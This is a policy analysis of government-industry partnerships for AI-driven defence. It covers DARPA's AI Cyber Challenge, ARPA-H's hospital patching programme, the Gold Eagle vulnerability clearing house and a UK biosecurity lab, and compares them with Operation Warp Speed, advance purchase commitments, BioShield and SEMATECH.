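DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research. Teams had to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In August 2024, DARPA (2024) announced awards of $2 million each for the top seven semifinal teams. A year later, the top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. ARPA-H committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the tools into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

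According to *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers cut 42 entrants to seven for the final. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours on 48 scored tasks from 24 real programs, including some that analyse network traffic and others that handle medical images. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. The organisers planted most of the flaws because a model might have memorised known ones from its training data.

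Teams could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, which proves it is real | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that closes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct judgment on whether another tool's alert is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A repair earned three times as many points as a proof because it saves a developer more work. An immediate answer earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report match (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions on a task that were accurate. Teams lost almost nothing at 90 per cent accuracy, 6 per cent of their points at 50 per cent accuracy and 13 per cent at 40 per cent accuracy.

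This penalty was mild compared with the burden of false reports in practice. A team that was wrong half the time lost a sixteenth of its score on that task, but a volunteer maintainer who received the same reports would waste time on half of them. The large penalty for wrongly linked findings partly made up for this.

In the semifinal, a team got credit for a repair only if that team had first proved the flaw existed, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. The organisers learned from this and, in the final, tested each repair against the triggering inputs from every team.

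### What the finalists achieved

The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. In the semifinal, teams had found 37 per cent of the flaws and repaired 25 per cent. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the organisers had also changed the rules, budgets and test software.

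The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The teams supplied repairs for 11 of them, all in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Six C flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the teams' failure to repair any of them is a reason to be careful with the 68 per cent figure.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That average covers any successful submission, including a correct judgment on an alert, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final and repaired 43 planted flaws, which works out to about $8,300 per repair. A maintainer running one finished system would pay less than that, because the seven teams duplicated each other's work. The real cost per repair probably lies between the two figures, neither of which includes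 the two years of engineering spent on the systems.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits to help the teams prepare for the final, and Microsoft and the Linux Foundation's security body gave expert advice. The credits were worth about $1 million in total at list price, compared with $22.5 million in prizes across the two rounds. DARPA kept control of the target and the scoring. Not every team needed the most expensive models. Trail of Bits, a small New York company, came second after breaking the work into well-defined steps and using mid-priced models for the parts that ordinary software tools could not do.

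### What became of the tools

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software and offered to help them commercialise the work. Four teams released theirs on the day of the results. Trail of Bits also made a version that runs on an ordinary laptop. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the full release of systems and test material was still under way.

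An open release lets a maintainer use the system without an AI company's permission, although the maintainer still has to pay for a model to run it. Attackers can download it too, but the larger AI companies were heading towards the same ability, so withholding the system would probably have delayed defenders more than attackers.

Deployment got much less money than development. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure, according to The Record. Split equally among seven teams, the prizes come to $200,000 each, roughly the cost of one skilled engineer for a year. Some of ARPA-H's $20 million was also for deployment. A free tool still needs maintenance, and a team that has already won its prize has little financial reason to do that work for a hospital that cannot pay.

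### Research directed at hospitals

ARPA-H launched a separate programme for hospitals, Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense (UPGRADE), in May 2024 with more than $50 million. The government can pay for success through a prize competition and leave the method open, or it can direct the research by choosing the parts of the problem, hiring a team for each and paying them while they work.

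A hospital may run thousands of connected devices from many manufacturers, and it can't switch off a ward's infusion pumps to see whether a patch breaks them. UPGRADE's teams are therefore to build digital twins, or software copies, of hospital equipment and networks. An AI system would search the copy for weaknesses, then obtain or write a repair and test it there. If the repair passed, the hospital would install it on the real devices with as little interruption as possible. Other teams work on the software platform that joins these steps. ARPA-H wants to cut the time between finding a flaw and safely installing a repair to days.

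The public interest in defending hospitals is unusually clear, because an attack on one harms patients at others. ARPA-H says ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, have forced hospitals to divert patients to neighbouring hospitals. It links this to worse outcomes, including an 81 per cent increase in cardiac arrest cases.

UPGRADE could fail even if the AI works well. A test on a digital twin is reliable only if the twin is accurate, and many hospitals do not have a complete list of their own devices. Manufacturers also control the software in most medical equipment, so a hospital may have a tested repair that it cannot install without the manufacturer's help. The $50 million budget is enough to develop a shared platform but not to install and maintain it in every hospital, since it comes to a little over $8,000 for each of the roughly 6,000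 hospitals in the United States. The best measure of success would be how quickly working hospitals install repairs, since good results in a simulated network could still leave real patients exposed.

### Gold Eagle and the queue for repairs

While the AI Cyber Challenge and UPGRADE fund new technology, Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate the response to the many security flaws that existing AI systems already find. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026, after an executive order of 2 June directed officials to create a clearing house with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who would take part voluntarily. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its members as the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the heads of the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, Homeland Security and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity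 agency. The Treasury houses Gold Eagle.

*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes how Gold Eagle handles flaws that companies and researchers report. Its software helps check whether a flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, an existing platform where the finder, the supplier of the flawed software and government staff can work on a repair in private. Officials are also supposed to decide which flaws are most urgent and tell the operators of affected systems what to do.

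A government is well placed to remove duplicate reports of software flaws. Anthropic can check its own findings for duplicates, but it can't compare them with unpublished findings at OpenAI or Google. If all three report the same flaw, a volunteer maintainer has to work that out alone. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who runs the company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that a clearing house would be valuable if it checked reports and removed duplicates before they reached maintainers. But it could screen only the reports sent to it, and she expects researchers around the world to keep writing to maintainers directly.

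Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to repair a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* describes its role as coordination. The record of federal agencies gives some reason to doubt that the government should give it the power to order repairs. CISA keeps a list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies must fix them by set dates. In Muncaster's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that agencies are missing those deadlines. The deadlines may still make agencies faster than they would otherwise be. But Krell also says that coordination does not create engineers or the time to take systems offline, and orders would not create them either.

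Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, notes that at launch the government did not name its private partners or specify who would run the clearing house from day to day or how it would protect the data. The White House (2026) said that the system would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it came with no new money. Moussouris doubts that the Carnegie Mellon University team that has handled VINCE reports has enough analysts, and reports lose much of their value if they wait weeks for review.

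Companies have reason not to report unrepaired flaws in their own products, because a report gives the government evidence that a regulator or court might later use against them. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail on what protection these companies would get. A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Legal protection for good-faith reports would help with the legal risk, and deleting technical details once a repair is out would reduce the risk from spying.

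The choice of the Treasury is harder to defend. Large banks were among the first to use Anthropic's Mythos, so the Treasury already had contacts with experienced users. But maintainers and researchers have spent decades building trust with the Carnegie Mellon team and CISA. Alex Stamos, a security executive, says that the private sector is coping well without the government, but also that the government should restaff CISA. His second point is more convincing. Several companies have started their own clearing houses, including Chainguard, whose chief executive, Dan Lorenc, is another critic of Gold Eagle. But like Lightwell, these services have little reason to help a small water utility that does not pay them.

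Lorenc sees an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Officials may know from intelligence work which industries an attacker is targeting, information that no software company can supply. Small local operators would gain the most from this advice, provided it was specific enough to act on.

Gold Eagle's role has become clearer and smaller since July. The White House had promised a system to "receive and patch" flaws at unprecedented speed, but in August CISA described software that would receive, check and sort reports to supplement private efforts. On 17 September, CISA moved its vulnerability reporting to a new version of VINCE that it manages itself (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). The new version partly automates the publishing of advisories and gives CISA better figures on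 its cases. It should make each analyst more productive, but it does not increase the number of analysts.

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports of flaws, but gave no numbers. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped. The most useful baseline would be the time from report to installed repair, both for flaws that went through Gold Eagle and for similar ones that did not. The number of reports received would be a very poor measure of the programme's benefit, as Project Glasswing's figures have shown.

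### A British laboratory and its credits

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab whose first tasks are to find new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will put in £100 million. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects, and the British company Basecamp Research will share its biology models.

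The laboratory will be an independent non-profit, modelled on the government's AI Security Institute. Public bodies responsible for health security, defence science and the regulation of medicines will take part, which should help its work reach people who can use it. For example, a vaccine designer can learn early what evidence the regulator will want. But the announcement named no director, site or starting date, and did not say how many years the £100 million must last. That sum would pay for a substantial laboratory over two years, but spread over ten it would be £10 million a year in a field where staff, equipment and samples are expensive.

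The companies' £200 million in credits is worth much less to the laboratory than £200 million in cash. Suppose the laboratory would have spent £20 million of its own money on AI models. The credits free that money for scientists and equipment. Suppose it then uses another £80 million of credits on extra work that it values at a quarter of the listed price, or £20 million, and never uses the other £100 million. The offer is then worth £40 million to the laboratory. If running the models costs the companies 30 per cent of what they charge, they have spent £30 million on the £100 million of credits used.

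The AI Cyber Challenge shows that credits can go unused. Zhang and colleagues report that each of the seven finalists could spend $50,000 on language models in the final, or $350,000 in total. According to DARPA's presentation, they spent $82,000, less than a quarter of that. The final lasted only six days, and the teams were probably careful not to run out, so a laboratory with several years might use a larger share. Still, the teams' whole task was to apply AI, and they reached other limits before they used up their credits.

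Access to less restricted models may be worth more than the credits. AI companies limit what their public models will do in biology, so a biosecurity laboratory might be unable to buy the model it needs at any price. If OpenAI and Anthropic give its scientists versions that answer legitimate questions, along with engineers who know how to use them, the government will get something it could not easily obtain elsewhere.

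The credits could also influence which research gets done. A scientist with free AI and a small cash budget will tend to choose projects that use a lot of AI, even if more wastewater samples would detect an outbreak sooner. The government could limit this by choosing projects before it allocates the credits and by reporting cash and credits separately. The laboratory should also be able to spend each company's credits on future models, since the best model of 2026 will soon be out of date.

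### The partnership Zelikow and colleagues proposed

These projects are small compared with the plan in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024). Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, wrote it with three others, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They wanted the United States and its allies to prepare for what the worst people in the world might do with the best AI. Governments would be formally responsible for judging those threats and would use their findings to guide work on countermeasures and preparedness.

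The essay argues that governments could not build AI defences alone because only a handful of companies can work at the highest level of AI. Private companies would therefore do most of the work. A public institution would operate both inside and outside them, learning from their research while protecting their trade secrets. It would also bring things that companies lack, such as classified intelligence and data from government networks. Zelikow and colleagues accept the decision in Washington and London to give civilian institutes the lead, partly because a purely military project would make it harder to work with allies and with the many AI researchers from other countries.

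The plan relies on making the work attractive to companies, because defence research would compete with commercial products for scarce staff and computing power. Zelikow and colleagues suggest long contracts that do not depend on each year's budget, and faster permits for a few urgent data centres. They advise against relying too much on nationalisation or blunt coercion. But they point out that the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, already lets the president require companies to take part, and even claim chips from a manufacturer such as Nvidia. Companies would therefore negotiate knowing that the government could compel them instead.

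In return, the companies would accept duties. The essay compares the companies to the early railways, which the law required to serve the public on certain terms. A company should not be able to use special government support to gain an unfair advantage over its rivals, and the government might have to limit which other businesses the company could enter. These rules would address some of the complaints about Project Glasswing, where Anthropic alone chose which security companies got its best model first.

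The plan creates a conflict of interest, which Zelikow and colleagues partly acknowledge. If private investors pay for most AI development, a government that depends on it has an interest in keeping AI companies profitable, but the same government is supposed to decide whether their models are too dangerous. Zelikow and colleagues rightly insist that companies "should not grade their own homework" and that governments need their own experts, but those experts would have to be willing to report that an indispensable partner had failed.

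The plan is much better developed for research than for delivery. It discusses ten practical issues, including electricity, land, chips and training data, that matter to someone building a powerful model, but it doesn't discuss how a rural hospital would install and maintain the resulting defence.

### How experts rank partnerships

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems first in importance, sharing information about threats and incidents second, and partnerships for joint investment sixth. When they ranked the same kinds of work by cost-effectiveness, a public collection of trusted tools and guidance came first, information sharing came sixth, and partnerships were not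 in the top six.

The experts seem to think that joint investment is important but expensive, and that governments and companies should do some cheaper things first. Their view modestly supports a project like Gold Eagle, since sharing reports costs far less than building a new laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the other cases in this section, because the agenda is largely about protecting AI companies and their models from theft and sabotage, which does not directly make a hospital safer.

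Three of the people behind the study work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security, and the paper discloses that partnerships and several other recommendations could expand the company's market. Standards for expert testing, which is one of Irregular's services, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. RAND arranged an independent review to look for this kind of bias. The rankings may well be sound, but it would be useful to see whether hospital managers and volunteer maintainers would rank the same measures highest.

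### Contracts that AI companies will accept

A partnership also needs a contract that a commercial AI company is willing to sign. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023), a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies about working for the Pentagon. Bowne found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite the way it buys. They preferred contracts that they could negotiate, that were awarded quickly and that let them change the product as they learned more.

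Standard federal contracts tend to fix the requirements at the start. That suits a familiar product, but an AI system is harder to specify in advance. Suppose a group of hospitals wants a tool that sorts security alerts. Nobody knows how many real attacks it will miss until the developer has tried it on the hospitals' own data, and the first results will probably change what the hospitals ask for. If the contract requires a particular design, the hospitals could end up with a tool that meets every requirement but doesn't work well enough to use.

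Bowne recommends wider use of "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most standard purchasing rules. A government agency describes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions. It then picks a company and negotiates the price, the stages of the work and who will own the results. The company builds a prototype, tries it with users and revises it. If the prototype succeeds and the original selection was competitive, the agency can usually order the full product without another competition.

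Setting aside the standard purchasing rules would probably bring in companies that now avoid government work, but Bowne's evidence is about what sellers prefer and doesn't show that the public gets better tools or lower prices. The rules exist partly to stop officials from overpaying or favouring a particular company, and an agency that sets them aside needs staff who can negotiate well without them. Bowne therefore wants the Pentagon to train its staff in both AI and contracts made outside the standard rules.

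Ownership matters most for protective AI. A company will often want to keep the rights to its software, and may offer a lower price in return. But if the contract does not let the government pass the tool to hospitals or hire someone else to maintain it, the public may have to pay again for the same protection. DARPA avoided this by making open release a condition of entering its competition.

### Public purpose and private skill

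The AI Cyber Challenge is the best evidence that a partnership can combine the public and private models. DARPA set a public goal and scored teams in a way that rewarded repairs, and it did not have to guess in advance which team would be best. Companies provided models and advice but did not choose the target. The challenge met two parts of the four-part test for past programmes, with a clear target and a good measure of success, but it had no regular buyer for the tools and no attacker who adapted to them. It is therefore better evidence of how to develop a defence than of how to keep one working.

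Companies might have done the work without public funding. Anthropic announced Glasswing only eight months after the final, with a general model that it had not built for the competition. By then the big AI companies had strong reasons to search for flaws, but that was much less certain when DARPA began in 2023. The public money also bought things that a company would have been less likely to provide, including an open test with published results and tools that anyone could inspect. A fair test now would be to run the released systems with current models and see whether they still repair more flaws than the same models do alone.

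A project can involve both government and industry and still fail to serve the public well or lack the skills it needs. Gold Eagle went to a department with close links to banks, although small utilities may need its help more. OpenAI and Anthropic know a lot about AI models, but a British laboratory that wants to detect an outbreak also needs people who can run a sampling network. Each side has to supply what the project lacks, and someone in government has to understand the technology well enough to notice when either side doesn't. Britain has a better start than most countries because staff at its AI Security Institute already test leading models.

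Installation is the weak point in the American projects, and a different payment schedule would help. DARPA could have held back half of the $8.5 million in final prizes until hospitals or utilities had used the winning systems for a year and installed the repairs. That would have tied $4.25 million to deployment, three times what the deployment prizes offered, without raising the cost of the competition. Some university teams might not have wanted to wait or do the extra work, so DARPA would have had to let them bring in a company willing to do so.

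## What vaccine and semiconductor partnerships showed

In July 2020, as part of Operation Warp Speed, the American government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, but only if the regulator authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. DARPA could similarly have tied its prizes to installed repairs. Warp Speed helped deliver vaccines very quickly, and people often cite it as proof that government and industry can build a defence in a hurry. But it had advantages that a programme to defend computers would lack. Other attempts to buy vaccines in advance, and one to revive American chipmaking, had more mixed results. They help to explain which parts of Warp Speed could work elsewhere.

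### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Pentagon announced Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. They wanted 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. A new vaccine typically takes about ten years, partly because many candidates fail and the last stages of testing cost the most, so companies tend to finish one stage before they pay for the next. Warp Speed saved time by running stages in parallel, and the government accepted much of the risk that the money would be wasted.

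Officials narrowed about 100 vaccine candidates to 14 and then to eight, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021). They eventually backed six. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditor, lists the criteria. A candidate needed promising early data and a realistic chance of starting large trials between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

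The six candidates used three technologies, with two companies working on each. Pfizer and Moderna used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. Janssen and AstraZeneca put similar instructions inside a different virus that could not reproduce. Novavax and Sanofi used the protein itself. Of the three methods, only this one had already been used in licensed vaccines.

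*Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the value of this variety with estimates by the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors. The four most promising candidates in 2020 each had about a 29 per cent chance of success. If their chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.71⁴, or 75 per cent. But three of the four used the same older technology, so a single problem could cause all three to fail, which lowered the probability to about 63 per cent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66 per cent, even though that vaccine had only a 22 per cent chance on its own. If a working vaccine prevents $1 trillion of losses, those three percentage points are worth $30 billion.

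The government ordered 100 million doses from each company before any of them had an authorised vaccine. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the terms of these first production orders.

| Company | Date and value of first order | When the government paid | US emergency authorisation by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020, $1.95 billion | After authorisation, as doses arrived | 11 December 2020 |
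| Moderna | August 2020, $1.2 billion | As the company reached milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | August 2020, $1 billion | As the company reached milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | October 2020, $1.2 billion | As the company reached milestones | None |
| Novavax | July 2020, $1.6 billion | As the company reached milestones | None |
| Sanofi | July 2020, $1.8 billion | As the company reached milestones | None |

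All the companies except Pfizer also received public money for development. The government could end their contracts if a vaccine failed, but it would still have to pay for work they had already done.

Under Warp Speed, factories started production while the trials were still running. Companies normally wait for approval before building much capacity, because a factory for a failed vaccine is a large loss. Warp Speed helped prepare 23 factories. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw building work, officials gave 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon lent 16 people to check quality at two sites. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having this capacity three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States. At that value, the government could afford to pay for several factories it never used.

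A single team ran the programme. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, led the science, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, credit this structure with joining HHS's scientific knowledge to the Pentagon's power and resources. The team insisted on similar trial designs so that it could compare the vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, told companies early what evidence it would want and let them overlap some stages. It still required large trials, in which the first two vaccines were about 95 per cent effective.

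### What it delivered

Warp Speed met its deadline for the first doses but missed its production target of 300 million. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target. Slaoui had spoken in May 2020 of "a few hundred million" by the end of that year, but Pfizer and Moderna later signed contracts to deliver only 55 million by then. Production then grew quickly. By 27 March, the government had distributed about 181 million doses, of which health workers had given about 148 million, and had committed at least $20 billion.

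Vaccination went worse than manufacturing. In BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), Slaoui admitted that vaccination was two to three times slower than planned. The programme had spent billions on factories but left vaccination largely to health departments with far less money. The government shipped doses to the addresses states chose, and assumed that a hospital that ordered 900 doses was ready to vaccinate 900 people. Many hospitals were not ready, because the same staff were treating a surge of patients. State officials also told NPR that the number of doses they could expect kept changing.

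The search for Covid-19 treatments went less well than vaccine development. Slaoui said that researchers ran more than 400 trials of treatments, most of them without a control group, so nobody could tell whether the drugs worked. Vaccine developers had a central team that set common standards and kept patients and laboratories from being used in small, inconclusive trials. The comparison is useful because the disease, the country and the emergency were the same. The treatment effort also had money and urgency, but it produced much less without an agreed way to test results.

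### How much Warp Speed caused

Much of the science was ready before the programme began. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traced American public spending on the inventions behind the mRNA vaccines. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had found in 2005 how to make mRNA that did not provoke a violent immune reaction. Canadian researchers had pioneered the fatty particles that carry it into cells, and work on another virus had shown which form of a viral protein made the best target. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies, began in 2013.

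The American government spent at least $337 million on this work before the pandemic, in 2022 prices. That is about 1 per cent of the $31.9 billion it had spent on mRNA Covid-19 vaccines by March 2022, most of it to buy doses. Without the earlier spending, the later money could not have bought a vaccine in ten months. Companies' own experience also mattered. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. Moderna and BioNTech had spent years testing the technology on other diseases.

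Warp Speed deserves less credit for Pfizer's vaccine than for Moderna's. Pfizer took no Warp Speed money for development, trials or manufacturing (Fortune, 2020), though BioNTech had money from the German government. The Hustle's *How Pfizer’s CEO and its senior team pushed the pharma giant* reports that Pfizer spent $500 million on an mRNA plant from March 2020 and another $1.4 billion on machines in April. Warp Speed began in May, and Pfizer signed its contract in July. Slaoui said that "90%" of the programme's contribution to Pfizer was creating a financial incentive. That incentive can't explain spending that came before the programme, although Pfizer may well have expected governments to buy a vaccine that worked.

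Moderna was much smaller than Pfizer and needed cash before it had anything to sell. The government gave it about $955 million for development, on top of the production order, and helped it obtain materials and machinery. Without Warp Speed, the United States would probably still have had Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, but Moderna's would have come later, and both companies would have had less reason to reserve so many doses for Americans. Speeding up vaccination is a smaller achievement than inventing a vaccine in ten months, but if the program brought mass vaccination forward by even a few weeks, it was worth far more than $20 billion.

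### What the government gave up by paying only for success

Because Pfizer carried the risk, officials knew less about its progress. Their staff could watch production in the other five companies' factories, but Pfizer's contract did not give them that right. NPR reports that the contract projected 40 million doses by the end of 2020, and that Pfizer raised its forecast to 50 million in the summer. As late as 10 November, the health secretary told television viewers to expect about 20 million doses a month. By early December the forecast had fallen to 22 million, and Pfizer released 16 million.

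Pfizer says it kept the government informed and that raw materials took longer to obtain than expected. Slaoui also thought the delays were normal for a new vaccine. But states were planning clinics around numbers that nobody in Washington could check. Officials also had no real way to enforce the dates, since refusing late doses from the only authorised supplier would have made things worse. The order had given them some influence earlier. Pfizer agreed to a comparable trial design after officials said they could not promise to buy a vaccine they could not compare with the others.

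Public money did not guarantee a low price later. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) reports that Moderna planned to raise its price by nearly 400 per cent. GAO found that five of the six contracts allowed another manufacturer to take over if the company stopped production, but not if it charged much more. The Pentagon had relied on competition to keep prices down. *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* (Morten, 2023) recommends better contracts and a non-profit public developer. Future prices are easiest to settle before the company has the product, when the government can still choose other candidates.

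### The arithmetic of an advance purchase commitment

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, made before the product exists. Suppose a company must spend $300 million to develop a vaccine and build a factory, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Each dose then costs $2 to make. A donor promises to buy 100 million doses at price p if the vaccine works. On average, the company breaks even when

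0.5 × 100 million × (p − $2) = $300 million,

so it needs at least $8 a dose. The donor pays $800 million if the vaccine works and nothing if it doesn't.

The donor may want to support a second company in case the first one fails. If the second company's vaccine costs the same but has only a 25 per cent chance of success, that company needs $14 a dose. A donor that offers everyone the same price must also pay $14 to the first company, which would have accepted $8. The table compares this with two other ways of paying, assuming the donor buys 100 million doses from each company that succeeds.

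| Way of paying | Grants to the two companies | Price per dose | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitment only | None | $14.00 | $1,050 million |
| Grants for all development | $600 million | $2.00 | $750 million |
| Grants for 85 per cent, commitment for the rest | $510 million | $3.80 | $795 million |

Grants cost the least in the example only because it assumes that both companies use the money well. A company that has already received its money may overstate its costs or spend too long on research that interests its scientists. The mixed approach, which economists proposed for Covid-19 vaccines, costs $45 million more on average but leaves each company with a reason to finish. Warp Speed relied on a purchase commitment for Pfizer, which could fund its own development, and combined grants with orders for the companies that could not.

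The donor also has to describe the product before anyone has made it. This was possible for a Covid-19 vaccine because the virus was known and the FDA could say what evidence it wanted. D'Souza and colleagues note that such a description would have been very hard to write for the atomic bomb or a Moon landing.

### The pneumococcal commitment

The best-known earlier commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion to bring it to children in poor countries. Companies that joined would receive $7 a dose at first, half of it from the fund, and then no more than $3.50. In return, they had to promise to supply the vaccine for ten years.

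GSK and Pfizer joined in 2010, and each agreed to increase its supply to 30 million doses a year. That was 15 per cent of the 200 million doses the donors wanted annually, so each company could claim 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid an extra $3.50 a dose, so each company's share would run out after about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million it had agreed to supply. The early extra payment therefore helped cover the cost of new factories, and the companies had to keep selling at the lower price long after it stopped.

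In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder wrote that pneumococcal vaccines supplied under an advance market commitment had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that a rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, spread more slowly in poor countries. Kremer and Snyder had helped develop the idea, but they acknowledged that a single pilot without a proper control could not prove how much the commitment had achieved.

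Critics including Médecins Sans Frontières and the sociologist Donald Light argued that the donors had overpaid. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were almost finished by 2009 and had profitable markets in rich countries, so the fund could not have caused their invention. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, did not qualify until the end of 2019, and it had also received grants. It sold for $2 a dose, which suggests earlier competition might have saved a lot of money.

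The critics are right about invention, but a vaccine that exists in Europe does little for children in Kenya unless someone builds a factory to supply them. The commitment probably brought that supply forward, though only an unknown share of the lives the vaccine saved can be credited to it. Defenders of hospitals and utilities face a similar problem. AI tools that can repair software already exist, but not enough work goes into adapting and installing them.

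### Project BioShield and the anthrax vaccine

A purchase promise can also fail completely. In 2004, Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy defences against biological and other attacks. That November, HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would receive the money only when it delivered.

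The vaccine proved unstable in storage. In November 2006 the FDA blocked a planned trial. In December, after VaxGen missed its deadline to start the trial, HHS cancelled the contract without having received any doses.

A 2007 GAO review found that HHS had signed the contract too early in the vaccine's development and that VaxGen had accepted an unrealistic schedule. When problems appeared, the company had little in-house expertise and few ways to raise more money. The FDA had also not yet decided what evidence it would need before allowing emergency use, so some requirements became clear only after the price and timetable were fixed.

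The terms protected taxpayers from paying for a vaccine that didn't work, but they set the country back two years. Unlike VaxGen, Pfizer had enough other income to survive a delay. Congress responded in the same month by creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which could pay for the expensive stages between research and purchase. BARDA later contributed to Warp Speed's success by giving Moderna $148 million to work on an mRNA vaccine against Zika and paying for much of the company's Covid-19 trial.

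### SEMATECH and the chipmakers

SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, is a different case because its members already had customers. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in the chip market. Fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods. The Pentagon paid about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, until 1996. SEMATECH soon concentrated on American suppliers of chipmaking equipment, whose machines all the members needed.

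In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chipmakers. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about 9 per cent, or $300 million a year. The savings may have come from avoiding duplicated work, because companies that had each been paying to solve the same problem could now solve it once and share the answer. Irwin and Klenow thought this explanation fitted their results better than the idea that companies needed SEMATECH to make them do more research.

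The finding still weakens the case for the subsidy, because a company that saves money by sharing research has a good reason to pay for that sharing without a subsidy. SEMATECH's members did so after 1996, when they chose to continue without federal money. The subsidy may have been necessary at the start, when competitors had little reason to trust each other, but the estimate doesn't show whether it was.

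American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993. SEMATECH's supporters gave it some of the credit, but other explanations are at least as good. Intel and others had moved into microprocessors, where Japanese companies were weaker. South Korean companies were taking the market for memory chips from Japan, whose economy was in trouble. A 1986 trade agreement had also put pressure on Japan to stop selling chips cheaply and to buy more American ones. SEMATECH probably helped the equipment suppliers, but nobody has shown that it revived the whole industry.

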